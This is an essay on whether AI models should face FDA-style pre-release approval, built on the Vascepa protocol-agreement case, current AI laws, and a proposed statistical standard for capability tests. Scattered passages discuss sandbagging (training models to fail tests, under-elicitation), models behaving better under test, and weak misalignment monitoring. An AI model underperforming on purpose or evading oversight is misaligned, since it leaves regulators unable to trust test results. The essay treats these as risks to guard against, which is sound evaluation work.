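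Amarin appealed, but FDAnews' *FDA Rejects Amarin's Appeal on Vascepa ANCHOR SPA* reports that the FDA's Office of New Drugs refused on procedural grounds to consider an early appeal. The reviewing division then declined to reinstate the agreement. According to BioSpace's *Amarin Corporation PLC Takes Another Fall*, the division said Amarin's evidence supported testing whether Vascepa prevented heart attacks and similar events, which was an argument for finishing REDUCE-IT. Two higher levels of the agency upheld the rescission in 2014. In April 2015, the FDA refused the application and told Amarin that REDUCE-IT could supply the missing evidence.

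Amarin then sued for the right to tell doctors about ANCHOR and won a preliminary ruling that August. The suit did not challenge the rescission. Doctors could already prescribe Vascepa for unapproved uses, and by Amarin's count, more than half of prescriptions in the year to March 2014 were for the patients the FDA had not approved it for.

In REDUCE-IT, whose results came out in 2018, patients on Vascepa had about 25% fewer heart attacks, strokes and similar events than patients on placebo. Amarin asked for approval to claim this benefit in statin patients with raised triglycerides and other risk factors (Tarius, *Background Analysis*). In November 2019, the same advisory committee that had opposed the wider use in 2013 voted 16 to 0 in favour (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Advisory Committee Votes Unanimously in Favor of Expanding Amarin's Vascepa Label*). The FDA approved the new use the following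 month.

### Was the FDA right to rescind?

The drug worked, but that doesn't settle whether the FDA was wrong in 2013. ANCHOR could support approval only if lowering triglycerides prevented heart disease in these patients. Suppose the FDA had thought in 2009 that this was 70% likely, and that each of the three outside trials had a 50% chance of detecting the benefit if it existed. Three failures would lower the probability to 24%. The two niacin trials may have failed for the same reason, but counting them as one failure would still lower it to 38%. That is too weak a basis for telling doctors that a drug is effective, especially when a direct test was under way.

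Amarin's best counterargument was that Vascepa is a different kind of drug from fenofibrate and niacin. In JELIS, a Japanese trial, 2.9% of patients taking Vascepa's active ingredient with a statin had a major coronary event, compared with 3.5% of those taking a statin alone. The FDA gave this result little weight because patients and doctors knew who was taking the drug, the statin doses were low by American standards, and most of the benefit was in unstable angina, a type of chest pain that is harder to judge objectively than a heart attack.

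Rosebraugh adds that triglycerides in JELIS were only about 5% lower with the drug, while coronary events fell by 19%. The drug may have worked in some other way. That possibility made Vascepa more promising, but it made triglycerides, which ANCHOR had measured, a worse measure of its benefit. Similarly, patients in the later REDUCE-IT trial benefited about equally whether or not their triglycerides fell to a normal level. In 2022, a large trial called PROMINENT found that another triglyceride-lowering drug, pemafibrate, did not prevent heart attacks and strokes. Some researchers suspect that the mineral oil in REDUCE-IT's placebo harmed the comparison group and exaggerated Vascepa's benefit.

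The FDA was therefore reasonable to refuse approval for the wider use, but it handled the agreement less well. ACCORD-Lipid's results appeared in March 2010, and the agency amended the ANCHOR agreement two months later but kept triglycerides as the main outcome. It didn't rescind the agreement until eight months after Amarin had applied. HPS2-THRIVE's results came out only after the application, which explains some of the delay, but the FDA could have warned Amarin much earlier that it might rescind.

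The agency was also slower to act against Amarin's competitors. Trilipix, a relative of fenofibrate, and Niaspan, a form of niacin, were both approved for use with statins. After ACCORD-Lipid, the FDA added the results to Trilipix's label and waited for the niacin trials. It didn't withdraw those approvals until April 2015, 18 months after it rescinded Amarin's agreement. The evidence against the two older drugs was more direct, because the failed trials had tested fenofibrate and niacin themselves, although withdrawing an old use is harder than refusing a new one.

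The dispute was largely avoidable. All three outside trials were running when the FDA signed the agreement in 2009, so the agency could have included a condition that lowering triglycerides would be enough for approval unless those trials failed to show a benefit. Amarin could then have weighed that risk before paying for ANCHOR.

The rescission worried other companies and their investors. Pink Sheet's *FDA's Special Protocol Rescissions Get U.S. Capitol, Venture Capital Attention* reports that a House of Representatives committee wanted the FDA to justify such decisions more fully, and that venture capital firms wanted more warning. The FDA then revised its guidance and explained for the first time when it might revoke an agreement, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Special Protocol Assessment Draft Guidance Adds Biosimilars*. In the final version, the FDA promises to give written notice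 and offer a meeting before it decides whether to revoke an agreement, and to try to identify other companies whose agreements the same problem could affect.

### How often companies use it, and whether it helps

According to the guidance, the FDA's drug centre made more than 1,000 agreements from 1997 to 2016 and rescinded fewer than 1% of them. Rosebraugh counted ten rescissions among about 1,000 agreements in seven years. The two counts imply very different numbers of agreements a year, but the rescission rate is around 1% in both.

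That rate understates the risk to a company with a successful trial, because the FDA has little reason to rescind an agreement when the trial fails. If 40% of the trials succeeded and all ten rescissions involved those trials, the rate among successful trials would be 2.5%. The risk is probably higher still for a trial that relies on an indirect measure such as triglycerides, and much lower for one that counts deaths.

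Cancer drugs account for more than half of the assessments for pivotal trials, according to Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *FDA Special Protocol Assessments Illuminate Evolution Of Cancer Endpoints*. Because cancer drugs differ from other drugs in many ways, it is hard to tell whether agreements improve a drug's chance of approval. *Clinical development success rates for investigational drugs* (2014) found that 10.4% of the drug uses that companies began testing in Phase 1 eventually won approval. But companies usually ask for an assessment after Phase 2, which only 32.4% of drugs got through, so drugs with agreements would have an approval rate above 10.4% even if the agreements had no effect.

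Comparing only Phase 3 trials doesn't solve the problem, because companies have more reason to ask for an agreement when the design is unusual. Suppose agreements have no effect on approval, and 70% of drugs tested with a familiar outcome measure are approved, compared with 40% of those tested with a new one. Suppose also that there are equal numbers of each, and that companies seek agreements for 20% of the familiar designs and 60% of the new ones. The approval rate will then be 48% with an agreement and 60% without, which will make the agreements seem harmful.

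The bias can also be in the opposite direction. The FDA refuses agreements for designs it considers weak, so trials with an agreement should do better than trials that were refused one, even if the agreement itself has no effect. A fairer test would compare similar protocols for the same disease and check how many of them the FDA's comments had improved.

### Scientific advice in Europe

The European Medicines Agency offers companies optional scientific advice on planned trials. *A Decade of Marketing Authorization Applications of Anticancer Drugs* found that 78 applicants for European approval of cancer drugs had at least one advice meeting and 18 had none. Most of the drugs without advice belonged to existing classes, so their makers could learn from earlier applications what the agency wanted. If drugs without advice won approval more often, the reason could be this familiarity rather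 than that advice was useless.

*Adaptive designs in clinical trials* followed up 59 products whose makers had asked the European agency about trials that could change as results came in. The researchers could trace only 31 of the trials. Of these, 23 had finished, including four that stopped early. Four trials had supported an approval, which is 17% of finished trials, 13% of traced trials or 7% of all the products. None of these figures shows what would have happened without the advice.

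A study could instead compare companies that followed the advice with companies that didn't, but this has its own bias. Suppose the agency recommends measuring survival instead of tumour size. A company that expects its drug to extend lives has little reason to refuse, while one that doubts it may keep the easier measure. Companies that followed the advice would then win approval more often partly because their drugs were better.

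### Delay, amendments and outdated measures

An assessment can delay a trial. If a drug would earn $500 million a year and its patent expires on a fixed date, a 45-day delay costs its maker about $60 million. If approval is worth $1 billion in total, the delay is worthwhile only if the agreement makes the FDA at least six percentage points less likely to reject the design of a successful trial. A reduction that large is likely for a new outcome measure but unlikely for one the agency has accepted many times. A company can avoid some of the delay by applying while it recruits hospitals and makes the drug.

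Companies also need to amend protocols after trials begin. For example, if patients have fewer heart attacks than expected, the company needs to enrol more patients to keep the same statistical power. The FDA can agree to the change in writing, and it tries to review such requests within 45 days. It should be most willing to agree when nobody choosing the amendment has seen which treatment is doing better. Otherwise, the company could use the amendment to pick a favourable analysis, which the original agreement was meant to prevent.

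A plan can't foresee everything. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) describes researchers who register the analysis they expect to be best, learn from the data that another would have been better, and report both. It mentions a project that registered ten additional plans, totalling 368 pages, for follow-up papers on new outcomes. A regulator could likewise accept both analyses, but should normally base approval on the planned one and use the later one to interpret the result or design another trial.

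Agreement can also keep a poor outcome measure in use. If researchers develop a better one halfway through the trial, the company may stay with the old one because changing it would mean negotiating again. The FDA can't impose the change unless the problem is serious enough to meet the legal test. This matters most in long trials. If new evidence has a 5% chance each year of discrediting an outcome measure, the chance over five years is 23%.

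An agreement that could expire at any time would give the company little protection, so the FDA should limit the exceptions to events it can name at the start. For an indirect measure, the agreement could list the outside trials that might discredit it, when their results are due, and what the company would have to do if they fail. For example, the company might have to complete an outcome trial before approval instead of after. Recruiting for that trial early, as Amarin did for REDUCE-IT, would shorten the wait.

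## What AI testing rules and proposals require today

A drug company asks the FDA to agree to its protocol because the FDA will later decide whether the drug can go on sale. As of December 2026, no agency in the European Union or the United States makes that decision for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The law requires the largest developers to test, publish or report, but lets them decide whether to release a model.

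| Rule | Who designs the tests | Minimum evidence | Can a regulator refuse release beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The developer, usually with outside evaluators as well | State-of-the-art evaluations and a report on the model's risks | No, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model later |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Whatever the developer's own published framework promises | No |
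| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | A published safety plan and a transparency report | No |
| US federal testing agreements | Government testers, for their own tests | None, because taking part is voluntary | No |

### The EU code and the Commission's powers

The AI Act has extra rules for models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. It doesn't specify a test or a passing score.

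A code of practice, finished in July 2025, gives more detail. It is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The code's safety chapter covers four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and large-scale manipulation. The developer chooses the tests for each, defines in advance how much risk it will accept, and decides whether the model is within that limit. Signatories commit to methods that will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk (*Code of Practice for GPAI*, 2025).

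The developer has to submit a report on the model's risks before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but it doesn't need the Commission's permission to go ahead.

The code also requires independent outside evaluators, with two exemptions summarised in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. A developer doesn't need them if it can't find anyone qualified, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, judged partly by benchmark scores. The second exemption resembles the FDA's clearance of medical devices that are similar to older ones. It saves money when the new model is similar, but benchmark scores may not reveal an important difference.

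The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules for new models since August 2026, and will be able to enforce them for models released before August 2025 from August 2027. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are strong but depend on the Commission finding the problem. Withdrawal also does little once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can keep a copy.

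### California and New York

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. The 2025 law that followed, SB 53, is much narrower, and a California Assembly committee analysis called it "very light-touch".

According to the law firm Mayer Brown, SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send the state assessments of catastrophic risk, and report serious incidents. Some of these duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires the framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, but it doesn't require the developer to meet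 any particular standard. The risk assessments also cover the developer's internal use of its models, which a rule covering only releases would leave out.

Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own published framework violates the law. This commitment is weaker than the one in the economic models, where the regulator fixes the standard, because the developer writes the standard and can change it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than one day's revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million a year.

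New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires a transparency report, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final law drops the third-party audits that earlier drafts required but keeps a duty to report incidents within 72 hours, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

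### Voluntary testing by the US government

The federal government employs AI testers but cannot require developers to use them. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had renegotiated earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, MeriTalk reports. Developers may give CAISI versions with fewer or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testing these versions is more informative because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out.

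The Next Web reports that in May President Trump rejected a draft executive order that would have required a 90-day review before a model's release. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), signed in June, instead set up a voluntary framework. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", who may get it before the public does. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

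The framework covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to do well or badly on it, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the test is any good. The framework was complete in August, but the White House still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should get verifiable evidence about such systems instead of having to take them on faith.

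In late September, six AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### What developers demand of themselves

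Because no outside body approves releases, developers' own standards affect them most directly. These standards typically name dangerous capabilities and set thresholds at which the developer must add safeguards.

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model reached one threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. To treat a model as below the threshold, Anthropic had to test it on the relevant skills and show that its researchers couldn't get dangerously useful results with realistic effort. The company also had to forecast whether more training or better prompting would change the result before the next round of tests.

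Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, had reached the threshold for stricter safeguards, so it released the model with them. In one trial, people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Plans by people who used a version of the model without safeguards scored about 2.5 times as high as plans by people with only the internet, according to the system card, Anthropic's report on the model's testing.

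This policy rightly placed the burden of proof on Anthropic, because an inconclusive test led to more protection. But Anthropic also wrote the threshold, ran the trial and judged the result. Missing the standard led to more safeguards but did not prevent release.

OpenAI shelved its newest model in autumn 2026 after tests raised concerns about whether it followed users' instructions and stayed within its permissions, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). This suggests that internal tests can lead a developer to hold a model back, but OpenAI made the decision itself and could reverse it.

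### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outsiders more access in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

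OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

METR had already shown how much an outside review can change the assessment of a developer's evidence. Anthropic had claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) was low. METR reviewed that part of the report in October. Its best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that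 Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR can only publish its view, whereas a regulator with an approval cutoff would have to decide whether to accept a review like that. The regulator might accept the conclusion for the current models, but it shouldn't accept the same evidence for much more capable ones. This kind of review also has part of the weakness Rodwin saw in company-funded drug trials, because the company chooses its assessors and controls what they can see.

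### The argument over drug-style approval

In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, proposed a stronger check. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Hinton wants an approval system like the FDA's. Companies would have to convince a regulator that a model was safe before releasing it. IT之家 quotes Hinton as saying that getting a drug past the FDA takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, and that AI should face at least a similar requirement. He also guessed that the world had only a year or two before the situation became much worse.

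Kevin Hassett, director of the US National Economic Council, said the administration was considering requiring advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, "just like an FDA drug". The White House then distanced itself from the remark.

The main argument for approval is that it gives companies a reason to produce evidence. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group that favours tighter regulation, says regulators may be most powerful when they intervene before a product goes on sale, because companies then have the strongest incentive to comply. The FDA's experience after approval supports this. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

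#### What approval needs in order to work

Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval works for drugs because of conditions that AI often doesn't meet.

| Condition | Drugs | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A clear product to approve | A specific molecule | A model that its developer or others can retrain or connect to new tools |
| Identifiable firms | A sponsor that submits the application | A few large developers, but also many firms that modify and deploy their models |
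| Measurable risks | Known harms, such as liver damage, with established statistics | Some harms that have never happened and may be hard to imagine |
| Visible testing | Registered trials that involve hospitals and outside scientists | Tests inside the company on a private model |
| Control of unapproved products | Insurers, doctors and police restrict the market | Developers can move abroad, and thieves can copy a model |

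They think the greatest obstacles are enforcing the rules on testing and release, and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Researchers running a drug trial can count cases of liver damage in thousands of patients. An AI company can run thousands of tests cheaply, but nobody knows how well the results predict a disaster that has never occurred. A model might also behave better in tests than in use.

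Some of the conditions have improved since 2024. The California and New York laws define who counts as a large developer, and the embedded assessors can see tests that used to be private. Training the most advanced models also takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it may be able to detect an unreported project. The measurement problem is harder, and METR's review suggests it remains unsolved even when a developer cooperates.

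Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval for AI. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and the first US federal drug law, in 1906, let officials remove products from the market but did not require approval before sale. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that lighter rules, such as reporting requirements, could help regulators learn what to measure. They also warn that under this gradual approach, the first catastrophe may be hard to recover from.

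#### Delay, incumbents and the meaning of "safe"

Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues against FDA-style approval for AI. It says regulators are too cautious because people blame them for approving harmful products but not for delaying good ones. For example, the FDA first approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after it was available in Europe, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The article cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year.

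AI models may be especially sensitive to delay because, by the article's estimate, they often last only 10 to 15 months before something better replaces them. A 90-day review would take 20–30% of that time, and a 30-day review 7–10%. The article's comparison with the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug is less useful, because that period includes discovery and trials as well as the FDA's review. The harm from delay must also be weighed against the harm a bad model could do, and nobody has a good estimate of either for the most serious risks.

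The article's second objection is that approval favours big companies, which can afford lawyers and compliance teams. This objection is serious at Hinton's billion-dollar figure, because a developer that only just counts as large under California's law would have to spend two years' revenue on testing one model. Expensive drug trials help deter companies with useless drugs, but expensive AI tests would deter developers with unsafe models only if those models usually failed the tests.

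The third objection is the strongest. A rule that models must be "proven safe" means little until someone defines safety and decides what counts as proof. If a regulator had to approve models with today's tests, it would either refuse nearly everything or accept evidence that couldn't support its decision. Approval based on such evidence might make matters worse by reassuring people. The article also argues that requiring approval for a tool that generates speech may violate the US First Amendment's protection of free speech.

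Opponents instead propose voluntary testing, shared standards and a quick response to concrete threats. But voluntary testing lets a developer refuse a test it expects to fail, and the lack of test science is as much a reason to make developers produce evidence as it is to delay approval. A regulator could begin by requiring tests for a few well-defined dangers, and have the power to refuse release only for those dangers where the tests have proved informative.

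### Medical devices that use generative AI

The FDA already has that power over some AI products, because software that diagnoses or treats disease often counts as a medical device that needs the agency's clearance or approval. In 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. The paper doesn't set binding requirements, so companies still have to meet the existing device rules.

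Approval is easier here because a company applies for a particular use. If a system drafts reports on chest X-rays, the FDA can ask how often it misses a tumour and compare that rate with radiologists'. A model that people use for everything has no comparable list of errors. A general chatbot also mostly falls outside device regulation if its maker doesn't market it for medical purposes, even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

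Since 2022, US law has let device makers agree on future changes with the FDA in advance. In its 2024 guidance for AI devices, the FDA asks the maker to describe the planned changes, explain how it will test each one and assess the risks. The maker can then update the device within that plan without a new application. This works for expected improvements, but a general-purpose model may gain abilities that nobody planned.

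The power to refuse also doesn't guarantee strong evidence, as the tiny number of cleared AI devices with tests on patient outcomes shows.

### Limits on how capable models may become

In November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a cutoff based on a model's capability instead of evidence about a particular harm. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want developers to agree on limits to how capable their models may become, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

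OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested perplexity as the shared measure, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of a text, so a lower score is better. Developers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI measures the loss on private computer code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. Under the proposal, developers wouldn't cross the first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour reached a specified milestone.

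Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Developers measure it after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They can then make the model much more capable through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. In Kaplan's figures, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A limit on perplexity would treat them as equal. It would also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned "may be a more dangerous path".

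Developers have the same incentive that led European carmakers to tune their cars to the official test. It may be stronger for developers, because one near the limit benefits from a bad score and could get one by testing the model on unusually difficult code. Kaplan noted that each company uses its own code, so outsiders can't compare the results. An independent body could fix that by testing every model on the same secret text, but the limit still wouldn't account for whatever a model learned afterwards. Kaplan's post also raised the idea of embedding outside evaluators in the companies, whereas neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks, according to The Rupture Brief.

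## Writing an evidence standard for an AI capability test

No current AI law specifies how much evidence would show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but a regulator could write such a standard with existing statistical methods. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model can't help someone take over a water plant's control system. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls this an inability argument, because the developer is arguing that the model is too weak to cause the harm even with every restriction removed.

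Developers can't argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability in every case. For example, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in a set of hacking tests run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). If a model has a dangerous capability, its developer has to show that the safeguards work, which takes different tests. The standard below is for a capability that the model may lack.

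| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Claim | A person with ordinary programming skills and $8,000 for computing can't use the model to take over a plant's control system |
| Margin | The model succeeds in less than 2% of attempts at tasks of this kind |
| Tasks | At least 60 from separate sources, drawn at random from a private bank |
| Elicitation | Safeguards off, tools and extra training allowed, $8,000 of computing per attempt, and a minimum score on easier tasks |
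| Attempts | Ten per task |
| Decision rule | The developer passes if the 95% upper limit on the success rate is below 2% |
| Protocol | Both sides sign it before anyone runs the tasks on the model |
| Expiry | Six months, or earlier if something triggers a retest |

### The claim and the margin

The claim has to specify who might misuse the model and with what resources. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to describe the type of attacker, the route to harm and the capabilities that would help. One of its example attackers is a small group of novices with about $15,000.

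In the water-plant standard, one attempt covers everything a person could do with $8,000, including retries. If an attempt meant a single run, a person who could afford 100 runs, each with a 1.9% chance of success, would have an 85% chance of succeeding at least once.

The right margin depends on how the tasks compare with the real danger. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test rules out expert-level help with laboratory problems. The margin can be that loose because the test is easier than real laboratory work and novices score 60% on it. A regulator should still apply the 60% threshold to the upper limit, not the score. On a test of 60 independent questions, a score of 55% has an upper limit of about 65%, which is too high. The model would have to get 29 or fewer right to bring the upper limit below 60%.

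With a 2% margin, 20 of every 1,000 people who tried to take over a water plant could succeed, which may seem too generous. The regulator can compensate by making the test tasks easier than a real attack, for example by leaving out the staff who would notice an intruder.

### Who chooses and holds the tasks

Public test tasks often end up in the data that developers use to train models. This usually inflates a model's score, because the training data included the answers. In an inability test, the higher score makes an honest developer's model look more dangerous than it is. A dishonest developer can train the model to fail the public tasks while leaving the rest of the capability intact, much as carmakers tuned cars to a known driving cycle.

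The tasks should therefore be private, but they don't have to be tailored to each model. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, that helps organisations build their own tests instead of relying on generic ones. That suits a company choosing a model for its own use, but a developer seeking clearance could build a test from tasks that its model happens to fail.

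It is better to use the same task bank for every developer and tailor the elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and training used to bring out what a model can do. Similarly, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI testers, recommends scoring every model the same way but allows different prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do. The regulator can add a few tailored tasks for a model with unusual tools, such as direct access to industrial software.

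The regulator, or an institute it appoints, should hold the test bank. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes a partial precedent, a planned programme in which developers volunteer models for testing on hidden data in a closed environment. The first tests cover quantum dots, genomics and video, so the programme doesn't yet show that the approach works for dangerous capabilities.

If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can record the tasks, and the regulator has to assume they are no longer secret. Four developers that each tested a new version every month, with 60 new tasks per test, would use up 2,880 tasks a year. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites a set of 510 expert-labelled contracts that cost an estimated $2 million. At the same cost per item, 2,880 tasks would cost about $11 million, and realistic hacking tasks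 could easily cost more. The regulator could reuse tasks if the model ran on the regulator's machines, but the developer would have to trust the regulator with a model worth billions.

### A minimum of elicitation

An AI developer can hide a capability by giving the model too little help during the test. Extra attempts won't reveal it, whereas enrolling more patients can reveal a harm that a drug company hid by running too small a trial.

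AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much the token budget can affect results. AISI varied how many tokens (fragments of text) a model could process while working on a task. About 8% of its hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. In one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with less than 30 million. A developer that limited the model to 10 million tokens on tasks like that could run 600 attempts and see every one fail. The calculated upper limit on the model's success rate would look reassuring, but it would account only for chance, not for a budget too small for the model to succeed.

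Better prompts and tools matter too. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which these elicitation techniques improved models as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is a claim about "a testing configuration".

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets a qualitative minimum, requiring elicitation to at least match what the relevant attackers could do and how people are expected to use the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that there is no clear point at which a developer has done enough elicitation, because some further improvement is always possible.

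A regulator can still set a stopping rule. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by checking whether more compute still extends what a model can do. If a model fails every dangerous task, its score can't show this, so the developer would need easier tasks of the same kind. It could keep doubling the compute budget until a doubling raised the score on those tasks by less than two percentage points. The gains may never fall that low. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance kept rising with compute and showed no plateau. In that case, the developer would have to test at the attacker's full budget, plus a safety margin.

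The easier tasks also reveal a broken or half-hearted setup. Before the main test, the regulator's own staff could work with the model and record its score on these tasks. If the model scored clearly lower with the developer's setup, its failures on the dangerous tasks wouldn't count as evidence.

Whoever tunes the prompts needs tasks that are not in the final test. NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final test, so a final test of 60 tasks would require writing 200–300 in total. It adds that the number of tuning tasks matters more than the percentage, so a regulator with a large bank of tasks could use a smaller share for tuning.

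### What 600 attempts are worth

Suppose the model fails all ten attempts at each of the 60 tasks. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit on its success rate would be 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5%. But attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times each. On average, a model's five attempts either all succeeded or all failed on about 80% of the problems. After a model fails a task once, failing it again therefore adds little evidence that its success rate is low.

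Statisticians measure this with the within-task correlation. It is zero if attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and one if they always have the same result. The number of independent attempts that would be equally informative is roughly:

effective attempts = tasks × attempts per task ÷ [1 + (attempts per task − 1) × correlation]

With a correlation of 0.3, the 600 attempts provide as much information as 600 ÷ 3.7, or about 162, independent attempts. The upper limit is then 3 ÷ 162, or about 1.9%, nearly four times the 0.5% obtained by treating all 600 attempts as independent. The table shows the results for other designs in which every attempt fails.

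| Design | Effective attempts, correlation 0.3 | Upper limit | Effective attempts, correlation 0.75 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tasks, 1 attempt each | 60 | 5.0% | 60 | 5.0% |
| 60 tasks, 10 attempts each | 162 | 1.9% | 77 | 3.9% |
| 60 tasks, 100 attempts each | 195 | 1.5% | 80 | 3.8% |
| 120 tasks, 5 attempts each | 273 | 1.1% | 150 | 2.0% |
| 600 tasks, 1 attempt each | 600 | 0.5% | 600 | 0.5% |

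At a correlation of 0.3, 60 tasks can never give more information than 200 independent attempts, however often the model tries them. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, likewise conclude that a fixed number of attempts is best spread over as many different tasks as possible.

The 600 failures support an upper limit of 0.5% on the model's average success rate, but only for the 60 tasks tested. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. An attacker isn't restricted to the tested tasks, so the regulator needs the limit for the wider population, which is 1.9%.

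#### Choosing the correlation

If every attempt fails, evaluators can't estimate the correlation from the test results, so the protocol has to set a value from other data. Zhou and colleagues found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 on programming problems. Mustahsan and colleagues found 0.30 to 0.77 on a test of AI agents, which are systems that use tools and work through several steps. The lowest value, 0.30, came from GPT-4o on the hardest questions, where the model succeeded only 6.6% of the time.

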